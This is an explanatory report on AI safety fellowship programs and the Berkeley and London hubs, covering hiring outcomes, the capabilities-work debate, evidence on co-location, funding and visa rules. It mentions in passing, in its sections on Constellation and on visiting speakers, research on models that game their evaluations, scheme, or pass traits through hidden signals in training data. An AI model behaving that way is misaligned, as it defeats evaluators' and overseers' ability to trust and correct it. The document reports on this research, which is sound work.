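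In the survey at the end of the extension, at least 60% of fellows worried that they lacked the technical experience employers wanted. Top labs, for example, asked for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering, and living near a lab doesn't reduce that requirement.

The interviews with employers also suggest that fellows have difficulty getting implementation roles, one kind of safety job at frontier labs. People in these roles build ideas from safety research into products without making the models worse at other things. The work requires senior engineering skills and can't be learned outside a frontier lab. The labs fill these roles largely from their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. Fellows have a better chance at research roles, where people test new ideas, especially if they have specific expertise, for example in evaluating language models.

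Newer cohorts have had more success. LASR Labs reports that at least one of its alumni works on OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations, and Anthropic's own fellowship has led to dozens of hires. This doesn't show that MATS's 2024 extension would have better results today, because Anthropic's fellowship began later, when the labs were larger, and differs from the extension in ways that matter more than the date.

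### Being near a lab and being in its program

Anthropic's fellows work for several months with people who could become their colleagues. Because their mentors work at Anthropic, they don't need to persuade another employer that a fellow is good. Anthropic asks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role there and tells them that strong performance may show they are a good fit, though it guarantees nobody an offer. It then watches them do work similar to the job before deciding whether to hire them.

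Fellows don't need to live in Berkeley for this, since Anthropic's remote fellows can also show a mentor what they can do. Remote and in-person fellows at Anthropic have the same employer and the same pool of mentors, so comparing the two groups' job offer rates would be a good test of whether location matters. However, Anthropic gives only combined figures. Even separate figures would need careful interpretation, because fellows who are willing to move for the program are probably also more willing to move for the job.

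A fellow with an Anthropic mentor at MATS has much of the same advantage. So does an Astra fellow with a mentor from Redwood or METR, though in those cases the possible employer isn't a lab. A fellow at another program in London, with a university mentor, may work closer to a lab than any of them without anyone there knowing their work. The 2024 extension fellows who visited Google DeepMind could meet its researchers, but one visit is far less than the months of joint work employers say they rely on.

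The high share of Anthropic fellows who join Anthropic is therefore better evidence that having a mentor at the future employer helps than that living nearby does. The two are connected, because labs and other employers provide mentors in the cities where they have offices. But an applicant who wants a job at Anthropic would probably do better with a remote project under an Anthropic mentor than with a desk in Berkeley and a little-known mentor.

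### Do fellowships supply the labs with capabilities researchers?

A program that is good at getting people into frontier labs may also help those labs with capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Critics of the programs worry about this. Fellows learn skills that are useful for both safety and capabilities work, and a person who joins a lab to work on safety can later change teams.

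Some alumni have in fact gone into capabilities work. In MATS's 2024 survey, 1.4% of the 72 respondents, or one person, described their work that way. Two others did so in September, too late for the statistics, but MATS named all three jobs. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities. Another combined alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and the third was in a startup program for companies meant to improve AI safety. Adding the late replies makes it three of 74, or 4%, though the startup is a doubtful case. (MATS had at first listed five people, then removed two who hadn't completed the program in the period the survey covered.)

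Clay's estimate is similar. About 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams. Some of them may do policy, security or other work that has little effect on capabilities, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on how many work on capabilities than an exact count, at least for the fellows in the data.

The labs' own programs have grown beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027. Three cover AI safety, security, and economics and policy. Of the other two, one covers machine learning systems and performance, and the other covers reinforcement learning, a method of training models through rewards. Both subjects have uses in safety research, but they are also central to making models faster and more capable. Fellows in these two tracks would fit the critics'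 description much better than those at MATS.

MATS replied to the objection in 2023 with three arguments. Most of its fellows were already doing graduate degrees in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so it expected most of them to end up in AI anyway. It also tried to attract people who cared about safety, by advertising mainly through AI safety channels and paying much less than an industry internship. (ARENA also selects people partly for how likely they are to choose safety over general AI development.) Finally, MATS estimated that one additional fellow of its typical kind working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It thought most capabilities researchers did things of little consequence, such as image generation.

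The argument about what fellows would have done anyway is sound but incomplete. A physics graduate who would otherwise have built recommendation systems for a shop would still have worked in AI, but would have done far less to advance frontier models than someone on Anthropic's pretraining team. MATS's comparison with image generation has the same weakness, because the MATS alumni on the pretraining team were not typical capabilities researchers.

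Still, about 35 respondents to MATS's 2024 survey had a job or internship in alignment or control, compared with three in capabilities if the late replies count. For the programs to do more harm than good, each person in capabilities would have to do about twelve times as much harm as each person in safety does good, and counting the independent researchers would raise that figure. This is possible, but believing it requires a very low opinion of the safety work. Alumni who had left the field may also have been less likely to answer the survey, in which case the real ratio of safety to capabilities jobs would be lower.

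This calculation assumes that a safety job at a lab is a good result. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, supports training programs and says they have had large effects. But it argues that many people who narrowly get hired at larger organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would have more impact by starting or joining organizations that bring others into the field. A program that followed this advice would have less reason to measure its success by how many fellows the labs hire.

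## What do fellows gain from working in the same building?

Fellows who work in the same building meet people outside their own projects, and programs in Berkeley and London rely on a few shared offices to make this happen. A mentor on another continent can guide a remote fellow's project and write a reference, but it is harder to connect that fellow with the people they would have met outside the project.

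### Inside Constellation and LISA

Constellation occupies seven floors in Berkeley and houses more than 25 organizations, which work on model testing, alignment, control, governance and policy. Fellows share the building with visiting researchers, funders, and people from frontier labs and government. Constellation's fellowships advertise 300 weekly visits and 100 researchers, while its job advertisement *Events Coordinator* gives a figure of over 200 people a week. The 100 researchers are probably the most relevant to a fellow, because that figure covers only people in Constellation's focus areas, whereas visitors could include people who came once for lunch.

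Fellows can most easily meet people at the lunches and dinners that Constellation serves every weekday. It also hosts lunch discussions, happy hours, workshops, a weekly seminar with guest speakers, and tabletop exercises in which participants act out an imagined crisis. All of this is optional for visiting fellows, so a shy fellow could spend three months there and meet few people.

Constellation has published an imagined day for its Founders Residency, a six-month stay for people starting AI safety organizations. Five of the six entries are conversations, although Constellation adds that most of the day goes to building the organization. The founder has coffee at 8:45 with an interpretability researcher who has surprising results to follow up, meets a visiting researcher at 10:30 to discuss models that game their evaluations, and attends a question session with a policy visitor at 12:30.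 At 1:30, a staff member walks with the founder and introduces a possible first engineer. Work starts at 2:00, and dinner is at 6:30. The schedule is an advertisement, and a fellow with twelve weeks to finish a project would probably have fewer meetings.

LISA opened in London in September 2023. Besides LASR Labs, ARENA and Pivotal, it has housed MATS fellows and PIBBSS, another program for developing researchers. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues also listed individual researchers with ties to Oxford, Cambridge, the Montreal institute Mila and Anthropic, among others. LISA offers its programs a weekly schedule similar to Constellation's, with lunchtime talks, a breakfast club and groups that discuss recent papers.

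Fox and colleagues gave two examples of what researchers lack in an ordinary office: someone who can help set up a package in PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks, and someone willing to spend ten minutes looking for flaws in a new interpretability idea. Few people would book a call with a stranger for either task.

LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* describes how Joseph Miller, a research engineer at the nonprofit FAR.AI, was studying a paper by Arthur Conmy for follow-up work and was able to question Conmy directly. Conmy, now a MATS mentor, had used LISA as an office while he was a MATS fellow. Researchers at LISA also meet people from outside research. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one tenant describes working with a UK civil servant who often comes to the office and talks to researchers there.

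### What alumni report

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the program and 54% had met a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey covered. The median fellow from the summer 2023 cohort had met six potential collaborators.

Although MATS is built around mentoring, its alumni valued their peers even more than their mentors. Peers were the most valuable part of the program, or a significant part of its value, for 82% of alumni, compared with 72% for mentorship.

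The 63% may be too high for all alumni. Only 46% of them answered, and those who had found collaborators were probably more likely to still be in touch with MATS. Even if none of the non-respondents had met a collaborator, the share among all alumni would be 29%, which is still a lot for a program lasting a few months. MATS doesn't say how many of these pairs finished something together. Nearly half of the respondents (46%) said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators, so the program had not met the need.

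Some of the connections led to new organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in a testimonial for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. He says MATS let Apollo's founders get to know each other and watch each other's research progress without committing to anything. This helped more than an introduction would have, because founders need to trust each other, and that takes weeks of seeing how somebody works. Other alumni credited MATS with helping them found the research organizations Timaeus and Cadenza Labs.

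Other gains are harder to measure. One respondent said the biggest benefit was a better picture of the field, which they gained through "an osmosis process" from seminars, peers, other people's mentors and parties. Another joined LISA because of MATS and met many more people there. But a close community can make people feel excluded. One respondent called the experience slightly negative overall because it had made them feel they had no place in AI safety and had slowed their involvement.

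MATS's 2025 alumni survey adds little on this point because its published analysis is inconsistent. The text ranks professional connections above skills as a benefit, but the table ranks them below. MATS also warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond.

Constellation's *Network & Research* goes further, claiming that some papers exist only because their authors met at Constellation. It features four papers, including one on how language models pass on traits through hidden signals in training data, but doesn't identify which of them resulted from such meetings.

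All of this evidence comes from people who worked in a shared office, with no similar comparison group elsewhere. Research on other workplaces is better designed, but none of it is about AI safety.

### Sitting next to teammates

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied 1,055 software engineers at a large online retailer and about 174,000 comments on their code. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. When the offices closed and everyone worked from home, the teams that had sat together lost much more contact than the others. Comparing how feedback changed in the two groups therefore shows the effect of proximity.

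After the move to remote work, engineers who had sat with their whole team lost 18.3% of their feedback relative to engineers who had not, or about 1.5 comments per program. The lost comments were disproportionately useful ones. Younger engineers lost the most, about 2.5 comments per program, while proximity had no detectable effect for engineers who were neither young nor new to the company. Women lost 39% of their feedback and men lost 13%, partly because women asked fewer people for comments once they were remote.

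Emanuel and colleagues also measured code quality after the retailer later began requiring three days a week on site. Engineers whose teams were in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than engineers on scattered teams. This is a large improvement, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of programs. But experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, presumably because they were helping them.

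These engineers resemble fellows in some ways. On average, they were 29 years old and had been at the company for 1.4 years, and they learned largely from other people's criticism of their code. A fellow on a shared technical project, such as those at LASR Labs, could easily benefit in the same way.

The study gives much less support for merely working in the same city as one's mentor. A ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states away, and a mentor in San Francisco who takes the train to Berkeley once a week is much farther away than a ten-minute walk. The study also provides no evidence about chance conversations with people from other organizations. Feedback from outside the team and the distance to those outsiders both changed similarly for the two groups, so Emanuel and colleagues used that feedback only to check their method.

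Engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback with each other if even one of their teammates worked elsewhere, apparently because the whole team then met by video. Admitting a few remote fellows might similarly weaken contact among the rest. The effect would probably be small where each fellow has a separate project, and larger at a program such as LASR Labs, where fellows work in teams.

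### Meeting a future collaborator

A randomized experiment at Harvard studied something closer to the chance meetings that shared offices are supposed to encourage. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, brought together 402 researchers interested in a medical imaging grant. Each attended one of three evenings in early 2012. The organizers randomly assigned them to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing one another's ideas in front of posters. Afterward everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of participants from every room and evening.

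Being in the same room made two people 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, raising the chance from 0.16% to 0.28%. Everyone had the booklet, so the difference came from meeting in person rather than from learning who was working on what. The estimate is imprecise, and Innovation Growth Lab gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fits the data) of 4% to 112%.

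The absolute effect was small. A room of 35 people contains 595 possible pairs, so an increase of 0.12 percentage points means less than one extra pair per room. But this came from a single evening, and a fellowship gives people dozens of days together. Boudreau and colleagues also estimated that sharing a room for the evening had about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital. Hospital colleagues weren't paired at random and have more in common to begin with, but the comparison suggests that a shared workplace has a larger effect than a single event.

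All of the participants worked within the Harvard system, mostly in and around Boston, and had an online directory of one another's research, but they still needed someone to bring them together in person. This suggests that seminars and shared meals matter more for fellowships than the city itself. Applicants for the Harvard grant also needed a partner, whereas a fellow usually arrives with a project and a mentor already assigned. Fellows may have more use for new collaborators near the end of the program, when they are planning an extension or looking for someone to found an organization with.

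The experiment doesn't show that people must stay together once they have met. Boudreau and colleagues distinguish forming a collaboration from carrying it out, and cite other research suggesting that people can carry one out at a distance. A remote program could therefore get part of the benefit from a short gathering, such as the in-person workshops Kairos runs. It is much less certain that a few days would let people judge each other as well as Apollo's founders did over a whole program.

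### Coming up with ideas together

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) used 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 to compare research teams based in one city with teams spread across two or more. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the older papers it built on.

In the raw data, 28% of papers were disruptive when the authors were in the same place, compared with 22% when they were more than 600 kilometers apart. The gap shrank to 20.4% against 19.5% after Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors. Scientists also choose whether to work with someone far away, so even the smaller gap may not be entirely due to distance.

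Research on how teams divide their work is more relevant to fellows. Lin and colleagues studied published statements of each author's contribution to nearly 90,000 papers. When the same scientists moved from local to remote teams, the share who helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%. In remote teams, 33% of equally cited pairs of authors developed the idea together, but only 23% of pairs with the largest citation gaps did, a decline that local teams didn't show.

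On this evidence, a fellow with a distant mentor might get more experience of running experiments than of choosing them, which would matter for anyone who wants to become an independent researcher. But Lin and colleagues point out that local teams may include more students working with their own advisers. A fellow works with a mentor much as a student works with an adviser, wherever the mentor lives, so the disadvantage of working remotely could well be smaller for fellows. Some mentors also choose the project before the fellow arrives, which limits the fellow's part in conceiving it even if they share an office.

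The measure of disruption is less useful for judging fellowships. A typical fellow is learning to do research and has about three months to produce something, and few programs would call it a failure to extend an existing idea. The papers also go back to 1960, long before video calls, and teams counted as local if they shared a city, even one as large as London.

### Peers can meet anywhere, but lab staff can't

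Most of what alumni praised could have happened in any city where a program put its fellows in one office. The peers whom 82% of MATS alumni rated so highly came to Berkeley because the program was there, and would presumably have followed it elsewhere. Apollo's founders got to know each other as fellows, not through a neighboring lab. The findings on feedback and new collaborations also concern people whom an employer or organizer had brought together.

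Regular contact with lab staff is harder to provide elsewhere, because a program can't relocate them. Conversations at Constellation shaped Sam Marks's views on how AI could cause harm and which safety research matters most, according to Marks, an Anthropic researcher. In London, LISA's speakers have included Tom Everitt and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Contact with lab staff might be more useful to fellows than another conversation with a peer, because lab staff see problems with the newest models before anyone else. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that, around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their researchers could publish. Fellows may learn some of what goes unpublished by talking to staff, though confidentiality rules also limit what staff can say in conversation.

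Speakers, on the other hand, can travel. Stuart Russell, a professor at UC Berkeley, has given a talk at LISA. In October 2025, Hobbhahn, whose organization is in London, spoke in Berkeley on whether developers can train models not to scheme. He was speaking at *FAR Seminar*, a weekly series at FAR.Labs, another shared office. A program in a distant city could bring in people like these for a day or two. It would have much more trouble getting the same lab researcher to lunch every week, so that a fellow could try the researcher's first answer and come back with a second question.

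How much fellows gain from sharing a building with lab staff is unknown. MATS's 2024 survey doesn't separate lab staff from other contacts, and Constellation doesn't say how many of its visitors work at labs. MATS found that several of the mentors who provided the most value were safety researchers at frontier labs. That is a reason to want a mentor from a lab, but the mentor can work remotely.

### Does one building narrow opinion?

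The same conversations that teach newcomers about the field may also lead them to think alike. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that funders and researchers who live and work in "the same handful of buildings" risk creating a bubble where people mistake groupthink for truth. A few ideas could then dominate the field's priorities.

Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal steps a model takes to produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academic language researchers have complained that newcomers to the subject rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. These critics have rival views of what matters, and a popular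 subject isn't necessarily a bad one. But fellows are especially exposed to the problem, since many choose their first research topic during a program.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of interviews with AI safety researchers, lists "not enough independent thought" among the mistakes interviewees thought the field had made. The interviewees weren't a representative sample, and the remark is about the whole field, so it doesn't show that shared offices caused the problem.

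Offices could plausibly make it worse, however. Constellation has funders in the building and introduces founders to them. A fellow hoping for a grant or a job may hesitate to tell the people at the next table that their research is pointless. Alumni also describe taking on other people's views as a benefit. One told MATS that the most valuable part of the program was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers." This is an efficient way to learn a field, but if the experienced researchers are wrong about something, the newcomers will probably be wrong about it too.

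Another critic objects to Berkeley itself more than to any office. *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble*, a post signed "Mr. Counsel," argues that people working on AI safety there rarely meet conservatives, classical liberals or others who could help them influence courts and legislatures. More debate over lunch at Constellation wouldn't solve that, since those people aren't in the building and mostly aren't in the city.

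The best reply to these worries is that new ideas often need a group that already agrees on a lot. In *aog's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer aog argues that close intellectual "scenes" can develop ideas that seem strange to outsiders but make sense within a shared framework. A researcher who has to defend basic assumptions at every meeting has less time to build on them. Transformer also accepts that close ties allow the quick collaboration and exchange of information that the field needs.

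aog names two influential scenes. One consists of Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic, and concentrates on practical safety techniques. The other includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaign groups such as PauseAI, which think catastrophe is likely and want to stop or pause AI development. The institute is in Berkeley too, so a shared city clearly doesn't force everyone to agree. Each scene could still be quite uniform on the inside, and a fellow who spends three months in one building may hear the other side mostly at second hand.

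Neither Transformer nor aog measures anyone's opinions. The finding that local teams produce slightly more disruptive papers is weak evidence against the idea that working closely together makes people conventional. But that finding is about small teams of coauthors, and the teams in a field can be original and still all overlook the same things.

Both offices say they welcome disagreement. Constellation's event page, *Unsupervised Learning 2.0*, invites "thoughtful critics and varied perspectives." Fox and colleagues promised that LISA would guard against groupthink by supporting many different research agendas, expecting some of them to fail. That is a more concrete safeguard than an invitation to critics, because it gives desks to people who disagree about what to work on. But their statement also lists "cultural fit" among the criteria for admitting residents, which could easily encourage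 groupthink.

London is also linked to Berkeley through the trustees of LISA's charity. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Ryan Kidd and Adam Gleave among the six. Kidd helps run MATS, and Gleave founded FAR.AI, which hosts the seminar in Berkeley.

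## Why Berkeley and London and not somewhere else?

The two hubs have founders in common. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founded both MATS and LISA, according to MATS, and Kidd also advises Pivotal. When a few people set up programs in two cities, their contacts and the available office space may influence the locations as much as the nearby labs do. Funders, universities and visa rules could matter too. Nearly all of these explanations fit Berkeley and London today, so it helps to look at what arrived first, and at cities that have labs but few programs, or programs but no major lab.

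### How the programs came to Berkeley

Berkeley had AI safety organizations before San Francisco had frontier labs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already in Berkeley when OpenAI started in 2015, and Anthropic wasn't founded until 2021. In 2016, UC Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, with a five-year, $5.56 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*.

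In August 2021, the nonprofit Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on threats to humanity's survival. Lightcone estimates that 500 to 600 people used it over the next year and a half. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS as a trial that autumn. The trial had been running for six weeks by early December, according to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021).

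For its second round, in summer 2022, SERI brought fellows to Berkeley for eight weeks, though it could have kept them at Stanford, which is much closer to Google's headquarters. SERI (2022) wanted fellows to share housing and offices, and promised them networking events with the Bay Area's alignment researchers. It had provided housing and an office for the first round and thought the results were promising. It didn't list the labs among its reasons.

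Many MATS fellows worked from Lightcone's office. Lightcone closed it in March 2023, after its leaders lost confidence that helping the surrounding community grow was good for the world. MATS stayed in Berkeley anyway. That summer, most of its 60 fellows worked next door to Constellation, which made it easy for mentors and speakers based there to visit, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). Constellation was then a project of Redwood Research. About 20 organizations and some staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy, used its office, according to the funder's *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023).

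In these years MATS followed the safety community more closely than it followed the labs. When it held a career fair in summer 2023, it didn't know of anyone from Google DeepMind in Berkeley.

The community and the labs have never been fully separate, though. One of Lightcone's leaders argued that people from the AI safety community and related movements had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the labs and the programs may be neighbors partly because both came out of the same social circles. (San Francisco attracts technology companies of every kind, so it would probably have had AI labs in any case.)

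### How London became a hub

The founders of LISA listed the labs first among their reasons for choosing London. Fox and colleagues described it as the only city outside the Bay Area with offices from all the major labs, including Meta in that group. They also cited London's links to government, its transport connections, and the many researchers and engineers who couldn't or wouldn't move to California.

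Google DeepMind has been in London since 2010, yet Fox and colleagues wrote that the city had seen little investment in places for safety researchers to work together. Hardly anyone ran AI safety fellowships anywhere for most of that time, and London was only about two years behind Berkeley, counting from the first MATS trial.

LISA opened in September 2023, the same month MATS began an extension phase split between London and Berkeley. Fox and colleagues said that MATS's extension and other programs brought regular cohorts to London because of all these advantages, and singled out immigration rules easier than those in the US. So LISA had a lab nearby and a steady supply of fellows who had trouble staying in the US.

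The UK AI Security Institute can't be the reason LISA opened, because the government launched it two months later, in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Rishi Sunak promised it would be a "global hub." An earlier government taskforce on frontier AI may have encouraged LISA's founders. The institute is now a good reason to stay in London, since it has hired people from LISA and some of its researchers supervise fellows at LASR Labs.

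The institute has also opened an office in San Francisco. AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* says the institute wanted to hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart and engage with more AI researchers. Even a government body with staff in London, near Google DeepMind, evidently saw an advantage in also being in the Bay Area.

Much of the labs' growth in London came after the programs had settled there. OpenAI had around 200 people in the city in April 2026 and planned to open an office for 544 in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports that Anthropic is moving from a base of 200 people to one with space for 800. Anthropic's Pip White cited the UK's pool of AI talent and institutions that understand "what's at stake with AI safety" as reasons. A company has a motive to flatter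 its hosts, but if White meant it, the safety organizations are now helping to attract the labs.

### Why Pivotal left Switzerland

Pivotal is the clearest case of a fellowship that left its own city for a hub. It began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), which ran an eight-week fellowship in Geneva in summer 2023. CHERI was particularly keen to host people working on governance because it had close connections with policy organizations (CHERI, 2023). In 2024 it changed its name to Pivotal Research and held its fourth fellowship at LISA in London from July 1 to August 30, though the organization as a whole did not move to the UK.

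A reader of the announcement asked why Pivotal had chosen London. The reader agreed that London offered more networking and better access to mentors, but thought that Pivotal would be harder to tell apart from ERA and MATS there and that mainland Europe had fewer fellowships. Pivotal Research (2024) largely agreed, and said its main reason was Switzerland's comparatively small network of people working on global catastrophic risks, or disasters that could do serious harm worldwide. Access to mentors wasn't "a huge concern" because Pivotal expected most mentor meetings to happen online wherever the program was.

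Pivotal also explained why it hadn't tried to build up a Swiss hub. Its experience suggested that fellowships alone are "not a great vehicle" for that, because they are seasonal and do little to keep people in a city long term. Fellows need a job, or at least a desk, to stay after a summer program ends.

This is good evidence that a program may move to a hub for reasons other than its mentors. It is weaker evidence about the labs' influence. Pivotal didn't mention the labs in its answer, and the neighbors it advertised at LISA were Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and the MATS extension, but some of those neighbors may well be in London because Google DeepMind is there.

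We also don't know whether Pivotal was right about Geneva and London. It published no comparison of how its fellows did in each city, so the move is evidence only of what its organizers believed. Its view that a fellowship can't create a hub on its own comes from three rounds of one small program. MATS's extension cohorts did help to fill LISA from its first autumn, but LISA also had permanent tenants, which Pivotal's summer program in Geneva apparently lacked, and this fits Pivotal's view. Pivotal still saw value in spreading out, and said it was considering future projects outside the established hubs.

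### Did the money decide?

Open Philanthropy has paid for a large part of both hubs. After the $3 million in 2023, it gave Constellation another $3.2 million for general support and $16.75 million for its programs and operating costs. It gave LISA £640,000 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space*) and another £563,600 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support*). Constellation's total is nearly 15 times LISA's, although Constellation also spent some of it on research and workshops.

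Open Philanthropy, which funded MATS, was interested in Berkeley specifically. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists connecting fellows with "the Berkeley alignment research community" as one of the program's aims and reports a grant of about $1 million for the second cohort. Open Philanthropy used the same words when it gave $2 million for the third cohort, according to its grant record. If MATS had moved to another city, it would have had to justify the move to its funder.

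Yet Open Philanthropy also supported programs elsewhere. By mid-2022, it had given nearly $750,000 to the fellowship in Cambridge, England, that later became ERA, according to the EA Forum. That was nearly as much as MATS got for its second cohort. So money was available outside the hubs, at least at first, and funding explains the hubs' size better than their location. Their size may itself be partly due to location, because Open Philanthropy's mailing address was in San Francisco, and its staff who had lunch at Constellation probably heard about plans there sooner than plans in Geneva.

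### Cities with labs and cities with programs

If the labs alone drew the programs, fellowships should also turn up in the other cities where labs have offices. New York and Zurich both have them, but none of the twelve programs in the earlier table has its base in either city. Zurich is an awkward case for the lab explanation, because Google already had a large engineering office there when Pivotal's fellowship left Switzerland. (Geneva is almost three hours from Zurich by train, so the fellows in Geneva weren't exactly Google's neighbors.)

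The Bay Area offers a similar comparison on a smaller scale, because the programs there are near the older safety organizations in Berkeley rather than the labs' headquarters. The labs may still be a reason for choosing the region, since Berkeley is close to San Francisco, but the location suggests that programs chose Berkeley over other parts of the Bay Area for some other reason.

Several places have programs without a major lab:

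- Cambridge, England, has had ERA since 2021. More than 60 fellows would have passed through by the end of summer 2023, wrote nandini (2023) in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*. But Cambridge is only about an hour by train from King's Cross, where Google DeepMind is, so it isn't a very independent test.
- Cambridge, Massachusetts, has the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs a summer research fellowship close to Harvard and MIT.
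- Chicago has had a fellowship for undergraduate and graduate students at the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2023)*.
- Washington, D.C., has GovAI's American fellowship, and MATS lists it as a hub for the extension phase. People go there for the government.

Each of these places has a large institution, either a university or a government, that is there all year and already attracts suitable people. A frontier lab can do the same, and so can a group of nonprofits like the one in Berkeley. This suggests that a program needs a permanent organization or group of organizations nearby, and that a lab is only one option. However, this is a rough comparison of a handful of cities, and founders often start programs where they happen to live or study. The comparison also ignores program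 size. The university cities may be able to support a program of 30 people but not one of 120.

New York is the hardest city to fit into this account, since it has universities, lab offices and plenty of money. Perhaps nobody with the right contacts has tried hard enough there, or the people who might have tried had already moved to Berkeley.

### How visa rules steer people

Visas help to explain why London grew up alongside Berkeley. In 2022, SERI's foreign fellows entered the US on B-1 visas, which are for short business visits. MATS wrote in its review of the 2024 extension phase that US rules typically limited non-citizens to visits of about three months, while the UK let them do independent research for up to six. A fellow who had just spent ten weeks in Berkeley could therefore go on to London for the four-month extension, but would have struggled to stay in California. (The review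 puts 45% of the extension fellows in London, not the 56% that MATS had reported earlier.)

The position in late 2026 depends heavily on which program a person joins.

| Program and place | What a foreign fellow needs | Help with the visa |
|---|---|---|
| MATS in Berkeley | J-1 visa, for exchange visitors; full-time participation | MATS provides the visa |
| MATS in London | Own permission to enter the UK | None |
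| Pivotal in London | Entry as a Standard Visitor, for up to 6 months; some nationalities need a visa first | Guidance and a letter of invitation, as of 2024 |
| Anthropic Fellows in Berkeley, London or remote | Full-time work authorization for the US, UK or Canada, and residence there during the program | None |

Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) told fellows to use the UK's provision for academic visitors. Under the UK government's *Visit the UK as a Standard Visitor*, scientists, researchers and academics may carry out research independently for up to six months. Anyone who wants to stay longer must be highly qualified, usually with a PhD, and currently work in their field at an academic institution overseas.

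New visitor rules came into force on October 8, 2026, after the Home Office's *Explanatory memorandum to the statement of changes in Immigration Rules* (2026) went to Parliament in September. They make it easier for employees of overseas companies to train in the UK, but visitors still can't take a job, a work placement or an internship, according to *Changes to UK Visitor Visa Rules in 2026* by the immigration solicitor Morris (2026). A fellow who enters as a visitor therefore depends on border officials treating the fellowship as research. The University of Cambridge reads the academic category narrowly and tells its departments that current overseas students don't qualify. The government's page applies the strictest conditions only to stays of more than six months, so a student may be able to come for a summer, but would be wise to check before booking travel.

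With extensions, the programs can also now exceed the six-month limit. MATS's main program and its shorter extension take about nine months together. Pivotal Research's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* (2025) offers extensions of up to six months, for a total of about eight months including the main program. A visitor from Japan could do the main part of either program in London, but would have to do some of the extension from another country or find a different visa. The advantage that helped to establish London in 2023 is much smaller now that MATS offers J-1 visas for Berkeley and runs longer extensions.

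The US Department of Homeland Security has meanwhile set a fixed end date for the stays of J-1 visitors who arrive from September 15, 2026, according to Wolfsdorf's *DHS Establishes Fixed Admission Periods for J-1 Exchange Visitors* (2026). Before that, visitors could stay for as long as they kept to the terms of their exchange. Grand Valley State University's *New Department of Homeland Security Rule Related to Students & Exchange Visitors* (2026) gives the maximum as four years. MATS fellows won't stay nearly that long, but a fellow whose papers cover only the twelve-week program may have to apply to the immigration service before starting an extension. The alternative is to leave the country, according to the University of Washington's *DHS Publishes Final Rule Replacing Duration of Status*.

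Anthropic's work authorization rule has some odd results. A foreigner could legally visit the UK throughout its four-month fellowship, but a visitor doesn't have the required authorization. A researcher from Japan could work at LISA as a Pivotal fellow but be ineligible for a desk in Anthropic's London workspace.

### Who can't come

US entry bans exclude some people from Berkeley. The State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* lists 19 countries, including Iran, Sudan and Burma, whose nationals have been able to get almost no US visas since January 1, 2026. Including countries under partial restrictions, the total is 39, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025). Middlebury College advises its students that both the full and the partial restrictions apply to J visas.

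MATS says it can probably host people in London if they have trouble getting a US visa. This is little help to Iranians, who need a visa for the UK too, because MATS doesn't help with UK visas. Indian and Chinese citizens must also apply before they travel, according to IOP's *Visa Information* for conference delegates, while Americans, Australians and EU citizens can visit without a visa. The UK has widened its High Potential Individual route, which lets graduates of the world's best universities move there without a job offer. ILPA's *Statement of Changes to the Immigration Rules* (2025) puts the cap at 8,000 applications a year. The route could make someone eligible for Anthropic's fellowship, but only if they had already graduated from one of those universities.

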